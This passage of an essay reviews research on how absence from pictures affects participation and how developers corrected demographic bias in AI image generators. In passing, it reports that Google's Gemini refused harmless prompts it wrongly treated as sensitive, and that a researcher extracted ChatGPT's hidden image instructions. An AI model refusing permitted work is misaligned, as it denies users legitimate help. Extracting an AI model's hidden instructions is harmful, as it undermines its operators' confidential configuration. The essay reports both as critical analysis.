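A weaker sense of belonging hinders participation only if it changes what people do, and McCarty and colleagues found little sign of that even in people's stated plans. In the corridor, the photographs had no detectable effect on whether students expected a career in their subject. On the website, students who saw some women were more interested in a STEM career (4.39 out of 7, against 4.06), but the effect of the pictures did not clearly differ between women and men.

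The researchers did find an indirect link. After seeing only men, women felt more threatened than men did, and students who felt more threatened were less set on a STEM career. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the feeling of threat, so students who already doubted their choice may have felt more threatened because of those doubts. The students had also already chosen their subjects, and school pupils who are still deciding might be easier to put off.

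Outside science, Wallace, Reeves and Spencer (2024), in *Celebrating organizational history triggers social identity threat among Black Americans*, report four experiments on organisations that celebrate their past. They argue that such celebrations can reduce Black Americans' sense of belonging and their intention to join, even when the organisation doesn't mention its history of exclusion. The experiments extend the evidence to race, but a Black applicant may learn something true from an organisation's history about how it treated people, which isn't possible from a generated picture of an office.

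### Clicks and enrolments

*Psychologically Inclusive Design* (2019) reports two experiments that measured people's behaviour. In the first, with a sample of 209,000, adding a gender-inclusive photograph and a statement to an online advertisement for a STEM course raised women's click rate by 26% but had no such effect on men. In the second, with a sample of 63,000, a similar picture and statement on the enrolment page raised women's enrolment by up to 18%.

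These are relative increases. If 100 of every 10,000 women would have clicked on the old advertisement, a 26% rise would add 26 more. That's a large gain for an advertiser from a small change, but most of the women still wouldn't click.

*Adding Inclusive Message to Marketing Materials Can Increase Women's Participation* (WIA Report, 2019) reports that the photograph in the advertisement showed women. But the photograph and the statement that the course welcomed women always appeared together. The statement alone could have produced the whole effect, because people who read it didn't need to infer from a picture that women were welcome.

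### A photograph in a job advertisement

Delfino (2024), in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, tested the effect of a photograph separately from that of other information. Men were the missing group, as more than 70% of social workers in the UK are women. In 2017 a national recruiter of social workers emailed people who had registered an interest, inviting them to apply. Most versions of the email included a photograph of a real social worker, either a man or a woman, chosen at random. The emails also said that either 66% or 89% of an earlier group of workers had received high marks for their dealings with families.

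Of the 5,417 candidates, 1,013 were men. Men who saw a photograph of a man were 1.7 percentage points less likely to apply than men who saw one of a woman, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delfino ran a second experiment with the same recruiter, and male photographs did not encourage men there either.

Information about earlier workers' marks did affect applications. Men were 7 percentage points more likely to apply if they read that 66% had received high marks than if they read that 89% had. Delfino's explanation is that the lower figure made capable men think their talent would count for more.

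The photographs did change what people believed. In a separate survey, people who saw the email with a photograph of a woman guessed that 74% of applicants would be women, and people who saw the one with a man guessed 68%. So a picture can change viewers' ideas of who does a job without making the missing group more likely to apply for it. This is a problem for any argument that assumes a change in beliefs will change participation.

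Women reacted more than men, and their applications were 7.5% lower when the email showed a man. In a sense this supports the idea that people respond when their own group is absent from a picture, but here that group was the majority. Some women may have wanted mostly female colleagues, and a man's photograph made that seem less certain.

The result for men is imprecise because only 807 men received an email with a photograph, about 400 for each version. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of nearly nine points to a rise of about five. These men had also already registered an interest, so the emails would not have reached a man who had never considered social work because he pictured only women doing it.

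### A film about a chess player

Riley (2024), in *Role Models in Movies*, found that a film, which is much more powerful than a photograph, had large effects on behaviour. In October 2016, 1,500 secondary school students in Kampala, Uganda, went to a cinema shortly before their national exams. An assistant drew a ticket for each student at random. Some saw *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of Phiona Mutesi, a girl from the Kampala slums who becomes a chess champion. The others saw *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, a fantasy adventure.

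The table gives the effect of seeing *Queen of Katwe*, in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Outcome | All students | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Lower secondary: failed maths a week later | −11, from 27% | −14, from 32% |
| Lower secondary: overall exam score | No detectable effect | No sign of a separate effect |
| Lower secondary: sat the final school exam two years later | +6, from 27% | +12, from 21% |
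| Upper secondary: overall exam score | +0.13 standard deviations | +0.20 standard deviations |
| Upper secondary: applied to a public university | +6 | +15 |

About 32% of the boys in the lower secondary class went on to sit the final exam whichever film they had seen, so *Queen of Katwe* brought girls up to the boys' level. However, the six-point rise for all students in that row falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Riley also couldn't rule out that the film had helped boys and girls equally in maths. The film had no detectable effect on English results in the lower secondary class.

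This is the strongest evidence that a portrayal can affect participation, because it measures real choices and exam results up to two years after a single outing. But the two films differ in much more than who appears. Unlike Miss Peregrine's story, *Queen of Katwe* has a Ugandan setting, and its lessons include making plans, studying hard and treating defeat as a reason to play again. A student could act on those lessons without caring that Phiona is a girl.

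Riley had school records but no survey of what the students thought, so the trial can't show why the film worked. If resemblance to Phiona were the main reason, students from Kampala, or those raised only by their mothers, as she was, should have gained more. Neither group did in the lower secondary class. In the upper secondary class, students raised only by their mothers gained more on a compulsory paper, but students from Kampala did not.

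### Pay, policies and preferences

Even if all this is true, pictures may matter little beside pay, discrimination, access and the law, and the studies give this objection a good deal of support. Delfino estimates that telling men about the lower share of high marks raised applications about as much as an 11% pay rise would have. Showing a man's photograph produced no detectable increase. Even a five-point increase, near the top of the plausible range, would only match the effect of a pay rise of roughly 8% on the same scale.

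Workplace policies may also matter more than who is visible. *Climate Control* (2018) pooled its own studies in a small meta-analysis and found that female engineers felt less threatened as women in organisations they thought had inclusive policies. The number of real female colleagues did not consistently predict how threatened they felt, so it would be surprising if pictures of women made a large difference.

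In Uganda, a student who failed maths could not go on to upper secondary school, and schools charged fees that some students could not pay without a bursary. About two thirds of the girls in the lower secondary class who saw *Queen of Katwe* still never sat the final exam. The film may have made them want to continue, but they still needed money for school.

Another version of the objection is that people mostly choose what they prefer. Stewart-Williams and Halsey argue that differences in career preferences are the main reason fewer women than men work in STEM. In a reply to their article, El-Hout, Garr-Schultz and Cheryan (2021) argue that preferences for STEM can change, and that the cultures of computer science, engineering and physics exclude women. If they are right, preferences are partly a result of people's surroundings, which include pictures. Preferences and pictures then shouldn't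 be treated as rival causes, though this doesn't show that pictures contribute much.

The objection is right about priorities. Someone with a fixed budget for recruiting more men into social work should look at pay and information before photographs, and a wheelchair user who can't get into a building needs a ramp more than better pictures. But the objection doesn't refute Ferreira, who claims only that absence can be "an impediment", which could be a small one. Pictures are also cheap to change. The cinema trip cost about $5 per student, while Delfino calculates that the 11% pay rise would cost the recruiter more than a million dollars a year.

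Publicity about the problem may discourage people. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, more than 800 students at an American university took a test of their unconscious associations between gender and STEM, and about half, chosen at random, learned their results. Among those who did, men went on to take more STEM courses, but women's participation in STEM fell. A headline about image generators that never draw female engineers might have a similar effect on some women who read it, though nobody appears to have tested that.

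### From photographs to generated pictures

The evidence applies best where a generated picture is used in the same way as a photograph. If a university illustrates its enrolment page with generated students, an applicant sees them while deciding whether to enrol, and she may not know they aren't real. Nothing about such a page suggests she would react very differently from the women in the website and advertising experiments.

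Other parts of this research apply poorly to generated images. Delfino's photographs showed real employees, so they gave applicants some evidence about who worked for the employer. Phiona Mutesi became a chess champion, while a generated picture of a girl at a chessboard doesn't show a real person's achievement. A viewer who knows that a picture is generated has less reason to treat it as information about her own chances, though she might still learn whom its publisher had in mind.

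Generated pictures are also only one of many influences, and each experiment compares just one email, page or film with another. Multiplying the effects they measured by the number of generated pictures a person sees in a year would be a mistake.

These studies also mostly cover different groups from those missing from AI-generated images. Most are of young female students, and several image generators show young women by default when the prompt is "a person". The audits give the strongest evidence of omission for older people, but no study here tests whether older people use a cash machine, join a club or book a video call with a doctor less often because pictures of these activities leave them out. The studies don't test the effect on wheelchair users or religious minorities either.

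An online course provider could fill part of the gap fairly easily. It would make two versions of an enrolment page with the same text and the same style of generated pictures, one with no women and one with several, show them to visitors at random and count who enrols. If 10% of female visitors normally enrol, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% would take about 14,000 women for each version, which a large provider could manage. A bank or a health service could run the same test with older people and its own booking page. It would be much harder to find out whether years of seeing such pictures elsewhere make people less likely to visit the page at all.

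## What happened when developers added the missing groups

Developers have tried several ways to add missing groups to generated images. Each attempt gives some evidence about why the group was missing. It could also show how much harm the omission did, if someone checked what changed for the group afterwards.

### Adding words to the prompt

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced one of the first repairs, a new technique the company would apply whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". OpenAI didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". OpenAI had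 apparently added "black" to the end of his prompt, and DALL-E 2 had written the word on the sign. OpenAI then told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, "with weights based on the world's population".

OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, but it didn't give the percentages before and after. Since the later percentage can't exceed 100%, at most about 8% of users said so before the change, which suggests that the omission was severe. The later percentage could have been anywhere from very low to nearly 100%.

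The added words worked without any change to the model, so broad groups such as women and Black people had been missing mostly because of the model's defaults rather than an inability to draw them. Adding a word can't help if the model hasn't connected it with the group, as with the Ewe surgeon.

OpenAI used the same idea in DALL-E 3. ChatGPT already expanded short requests into longer prompts, and in an early trial the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe more varied people. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) acknowledges that such rewriting can change a prompt's meaning or go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human traits to things that weren't human.

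OpenAI also scored several versions of the prompt rewriting on how well they matched the behaviour it wanted. The untuned system scored 60.8, tuning the instructions raised this to 64.0, and having another language model rewrite the prompt a second time raised it to 77.1. OpenAI first released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores are only meaningful relative to each other, but by this measure users got about a fifth of the improvement OpenAI had achieved in testing.

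Ferreira thinks that the long episodes about judges and pastors bypassed this correction, but later tests by OpenAI suggest that it had little effect even on short prompts. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation, using short prompts such as "a doctor". DALL-E 3 drew White people 90% of the time and men 86% of the time. Ferreira's 80 main figures were about as uniform, at 90% White and 95% men. The comparison is rough because the prompts covered different roles.

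OpenAI may also have weakened the correction before Ferreira's study. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. They required ChatGPT to specify the gender and ancestry of people in pictures, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The equal-probability rule had disappeared a month later, and Ferreira's paper dates from June 2024.

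### Changing the model and its data

AlDahoul and colleagues changed the model as well as what went into it. Their system, SDXL-Inc, is a version of SDXL that lets users choose the mix of people. They built it in three steps:

1. They asked SDXL for pictures of people in 21 professions, naming a race and a gender each time. Six races and two genders gave 12 sets of pictures.
2. They trained SDXL a little further on each set, which produced 12 variants. One variant tends to draw Indian women, for example, and another White men.
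3. When someone enters a prompt, the system picks a variant at random, using whatever probabilities the user has set.

When the researchers set equal probabilities for each race and gender, the prompt "a photo of a person" produced nearly equal numbers of each race and an even split between men and women. In the original SDXL's images, 47% of the people were White, 3% were Asian and 65% were men. The correction also worked for words that the researchers hadn't used in training, such as "winner", "poor" and "criminal". Across 16 such words and professions, the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7, where 0 would mean an even split every time.

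SDXL generated all the pictures used to train SDXL-Inc, which is further evidence that SDXL could already draw these people but did so too rarely. The researchers also had GPT-4 change the prompts, and this drastically reduced the imbalance too.

SDXL-Inc fixed the default without new photographs, but it can't draw a group any better than SDXL does. SDXL showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes, so drawing more of them would only have repeated the stereotype. Showing more of the variety within a group required new photographs, so the researchers made another model, SDXL-Div, by training SDXL on pictures of real faces from Flickr. The average similarity among pictures of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41, on a scale where identical pictures score 1.

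OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training pictures created or amplified bias towards certain groups. The filters for sexual content removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, partly because the web contains so many sexualised pictures of them. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters and targeted narrower categories, such as graphic sexual content. OpenAI doesn't say how much the change raised women's share of the output.

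### Pictures from the people concerned

Some groups need new photographs because the model draws them badly even on request. When Microsoft reviewed images generated from 662 prompts about disability, it found that images of people with dwarfism, blind people and people with low vision had defects more often. Thieme and colleagues therefore paid three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States to each build a collection of 400 photographs.

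The organisations sorted their photographs by theme, such as education or work. In each photograph, they drew boxes around up to five important people or objects, such as a white cane. Each organisation chose its own vocabulary. The Kenyan one preferred "people of short stature" and the American one "people with dwarfism".

Collecting even 400 photographs was hard. The organisation for people with vision impairments ended up with 13 pictures of farming and seven of digital work. It also left out photographs that included strangers, who couldn't give consent. The American representative avoided needing parents' consent by asking adult members for photographs from their own childhoods. Her community includes people with about 400 types of dwarfism, so her whole collection could have shown each type only once.

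Such a collection would have little effect in a training set like LAION's 400 million pictures, because it would make up only one picture in a million. Developers could instead use it to tune a finished model, or to train software that scores new pictures by the community's standards. Thieme and colleagues did not retrain an image generator, so their study doesn't show how much the collections would improve the pictures.

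Tuning on these photographs may also fail to change whom a model draws by default. The American representative's labels gave each person's age, gender, race or culture, type of dwarfism and activity. If the training captions also mention dwarfism every time, a model could learn to draw "a woman with dwarfism at her desk" very well and still never draw a woman with dwarfism when the prompt is "a woman at her desk". Adding 500 photographs captioned "female doctor" has the same problem. To change the default, a developer would have to give some of the photographs captions that don't mention dwarfism. Ottobock's Dear AI collection may face the same difficulty.

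### Gemini and the objection from accuracy

Critics object that correcting an omission makes pictures less accurate and overrides the user's request. Their best-known example is Google's Gemini. In February 2024 its image generator produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and apparently refused to draw white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

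In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

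The first failure supports the objection to corrections that ignore the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't support leaving the defaults alone. A request for "someone walking a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, implies nothing about the person's race, so showing a range of people is no less accurate. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies race, and for German soldiers in 1943 history mostly determines it. Prompts such as "a market in medieval London" are harder, because most people there were white but perhaps not all.

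The Gemini pictures didn't help the people they added, either. A picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform obscures whom the Nazis persecuted. Under the six-part definition of erasure, a critic could name Nazi racism as the target and an accurate picture of Nazi soldiers as the alternative.

Overcorrection is also easier to notice than omission, because a single picture of a Black Nazi soldier is obviously wrong and a single picture of a white male judge is not. Developers may therefore face more pressure to weaken a correction than to strengthen it, even if the omission affects far more pictures.

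OpenAI's comparison of its two generators shows that variety and accuracy can rise together. The table gives results for prompts about one person, except in the last row, which shows how often pictures had the expected demographics when the prompt implied them, as in "the founding fathers".

| | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
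| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave both men and women in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Pictures with the expected demographics | 92% | 97% |

This is good evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, but it doesn't show what caused either improvement. The newer generator has a completely different design, and it may be better at recognising when a prompt leaves room for variety. OpenAI also wrote the accuracy test, and one of the test's prompts was "A stereotypical Indian person", for which any variety counts as an error.

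The gains were also uneven. An increase in the share of Black people accounts for most of the fall in the White share, while the combined share of the three Asian groups fell from 7% to 4%. For more than half of the prompts, all 20 pictures still showed the same gender. A company could accurately announce that its pictures had become more diverse, even though East Asian users would see fewer people like themselves.

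It isn't clear whether the improvement lasted. In Balestrio's audit of a later OpenAI generator, only about 2% of the people were labelled Black, though that may reflect the different prompts and software. OpenAI could settle the question by repeating its test, but its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 include no figures on who appears by default.

### The same mix for everything

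Ferreira makes a different complaint about accuracy, that the mix of pastors ChatGPT produced bears no relation to the real mix of American clergy. When ChatGPT wrote 20 episodes in which it had to state the pastor's race and gender, five pastors were White, four Black, four Latino, four Asian and three Middle Eastern. Each batch of ten had exactly five women. ChatGPT was probably sharing out the roles deliberately. Ferreira supposes it chose at random, but independent draws with equal chances would produce results this even only about once in 300 tries.

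Ferreira concludes that such a system "simply gives up on trying to represent demographics". If a generic scene has no correct mix, equal shares are no worse than any others, so the criticism is weak there. But it is sound when the prompt contains a clue about who would be present. A system that gives the same five groups equal shares in a village church in Poland and a megachurch in Lagos ignores the setting, which determines who belongs in the picture. SDXL-Inc would probably also have this problem, because it picks a variant regardless of the prompt. With equal shares, it would use a White variant for only one Viking in six.

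OpenAI's target has changed. In 2022 it used the world's population, and by late 2023 ChatGPT's instructions specified equal probabilities. In 2025 OpenAI said it wanted pictures to reflect the context and a relevant range of possibilities, and eventually the user's location. Using the location would suit a teacher in Nairobi who wants pictures of Kenyan classrooms. It would help small minorities less, because they would be rare in the pictures of every country where they live.

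A correction also changes only the traits the developer chooses to include. Ferreira noticed that most of the adults DALL-E 3 drew looked between 20 and 45, although ChatGPT, when asked, correctly answered that judges and pastors tend to be older. OpenAI's tests in 2025 covered gender, race and skin tone, but not age or disability. Older people could therefore remain missing from the images even if every result in those tests improved.

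### Asking for the person one wants

Some people would rather let users specify whom they want in a picture than have a hidden correction do it. Automatic rewriting can get in users' way. Popular AI describes a developer who asked for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer wanted to know how to leave ethnicity unspecified. Another user found that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next, which makes a storyboard useless.

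Popular AI also cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a given picture. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The figure covers rewriting of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss came from adding demographic words. OpenAI now lets developers who use its programming interface read the rewritten prompt, so they can at least see what the system has added.

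Asking for a missing group in the prompt works well when the request is simple and the model has learned to depict that group. Ferreira found that it could fail when the prompt described many people. One prompt asked for ten American pastors, seven men and three women, and specified that six of the ten should be White, two African American, one Hispanic and one Asian. DALL-E 3 drew 21 adults, 14 of them White and only three of them women. Newer models follow instructions better, so this failure may be rarer now.

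Describing one person's ethnicity in a prompt can also change how the model depicts someone else. OpenAI tested a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside "an Asian man" with a guitar, and DALL-E 3 tended to make the violinist Asian too. It didn't do this when the prompt described the guitarist as African. A user who wants a mixed group may therefore have to describe everyone in it.

A general request for fairness may only replace one default with another. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT made one picture for each of 11 occupations. Nine people were white and seven were men. When the writer repeated the prompts with an instruction to avoid stereotypes about gender, race, age or background, nearly everyone became a woman of ambiguous race, usually with short dark hair. (The article describes the line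 cook as a woman in one passage and a man in another.) In ten of the 11 occupations, the person's age changed by less than a decade. One picture per prompt is too few for an audit, but the results suggest that users get more from describing a particular person than from asking for an unbiased picture.

The main weakness of this reply is that the user is often not the person who is missing. Someone who needs a picture of a bus stop for a leaflet has no reason to type "with a wheelchair user", and probably won't notice that nobody in the picture uses one. Wheelchair users who later read the leaflet can't change the prompt. User choice can fix a tool that works badly for its user, but it does little about what everyone else sees. Letting users set a mix once, as SDXL-Inc does, would help those who think of doing so.

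### Visibility without power

None of the teams behind these repairs measured participation. OpenAI counted the people in its pictures and asked users whether the pictures looked diverse. AlDahoul and colleagues measured viewers' estimates, and Thieme and colleagues recorded what the work meant to three representatives. The closest thing to better participation is the case of Jess Smith, who could finally make a picture of a woman with one arm after OpenAI updated its model. Researchers could test that benefit by asking people with and without limb differences to make a headshot before and after an update, and counting how many attempts each person needs.

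Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called OpenAI's 2022 change to DALL-E 2 "a sticking plaster" that left society as it was. *Provocation* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) raises a similar doubt with an invented case. Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who works to preserve her culture, labels photographs of Vietnamese objects for a technology company, which pays her once and keeps the data and the improved model. If the company then charges for the model, she has to pay to use something she helped make.

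Other people's use of the model may not help her much either. An advertising firm might show accurate pictures of Vietnamese people to millions of viewers, but Dalal and colleagues cite media scholars who argue that representation alone doesn't improve a group's material circumstances. A textbook publisher that can generate accurate pictures may even stop paying Vietnamese consultants. Others could use the model for impersonation, misinformation or violent and sexual pictures.

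Because the case is invented, it shows how these harms could happen but not how often they do. It still suggests that even if being left out of images hinders a group's participation, adding the group may not be enough to restore it. Adding the group could even reduce participation directly by taking away paid work, because a shop that can generate a convincing wheelchair user for its catalogue has less reason to hire a disabled model.

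The risks are a much stronger objection to collecting new photographs of a group than to changing a model's defaults. New photographs can teach a model to imitate the group's members more convincingly. Adding words to prompts requires no new photographs, and SDXL-Inc learned only from pictures that SDXL could already make, so neither gives someone who makes fakes much that they couldn't get by prompting the original model.

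Some groups may reasonably prefer that a system keep working poorly for them. Dalal and colleagues mention queer researchers who noticed that voice-cloning tools worked less well for gay speakers but decided not to build a better tool, because others might use it to watch or mock gay people.

Dalal and colleagues want groups to have more control over how they are included, though they don't oppose inclusion itself. Their main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit that built its own data platform and a system for transcribing the Māori language. It gives outsiders access to its data only if they respect Māori values, keep to what people have consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori. Dalal and colleagues also suggest paying communities royalties for as long as a model uses their data.

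The Microsoft project gave its partners more say than Thuy had. The representatives worked on it three days a week for three months and decided which pictures to include and what to call the people in them. But the organisations also agreed to release their collections openly. That helps other developers include the organisations' members, but it also makes it harder for the organisations to refuse a developer they don't trust.
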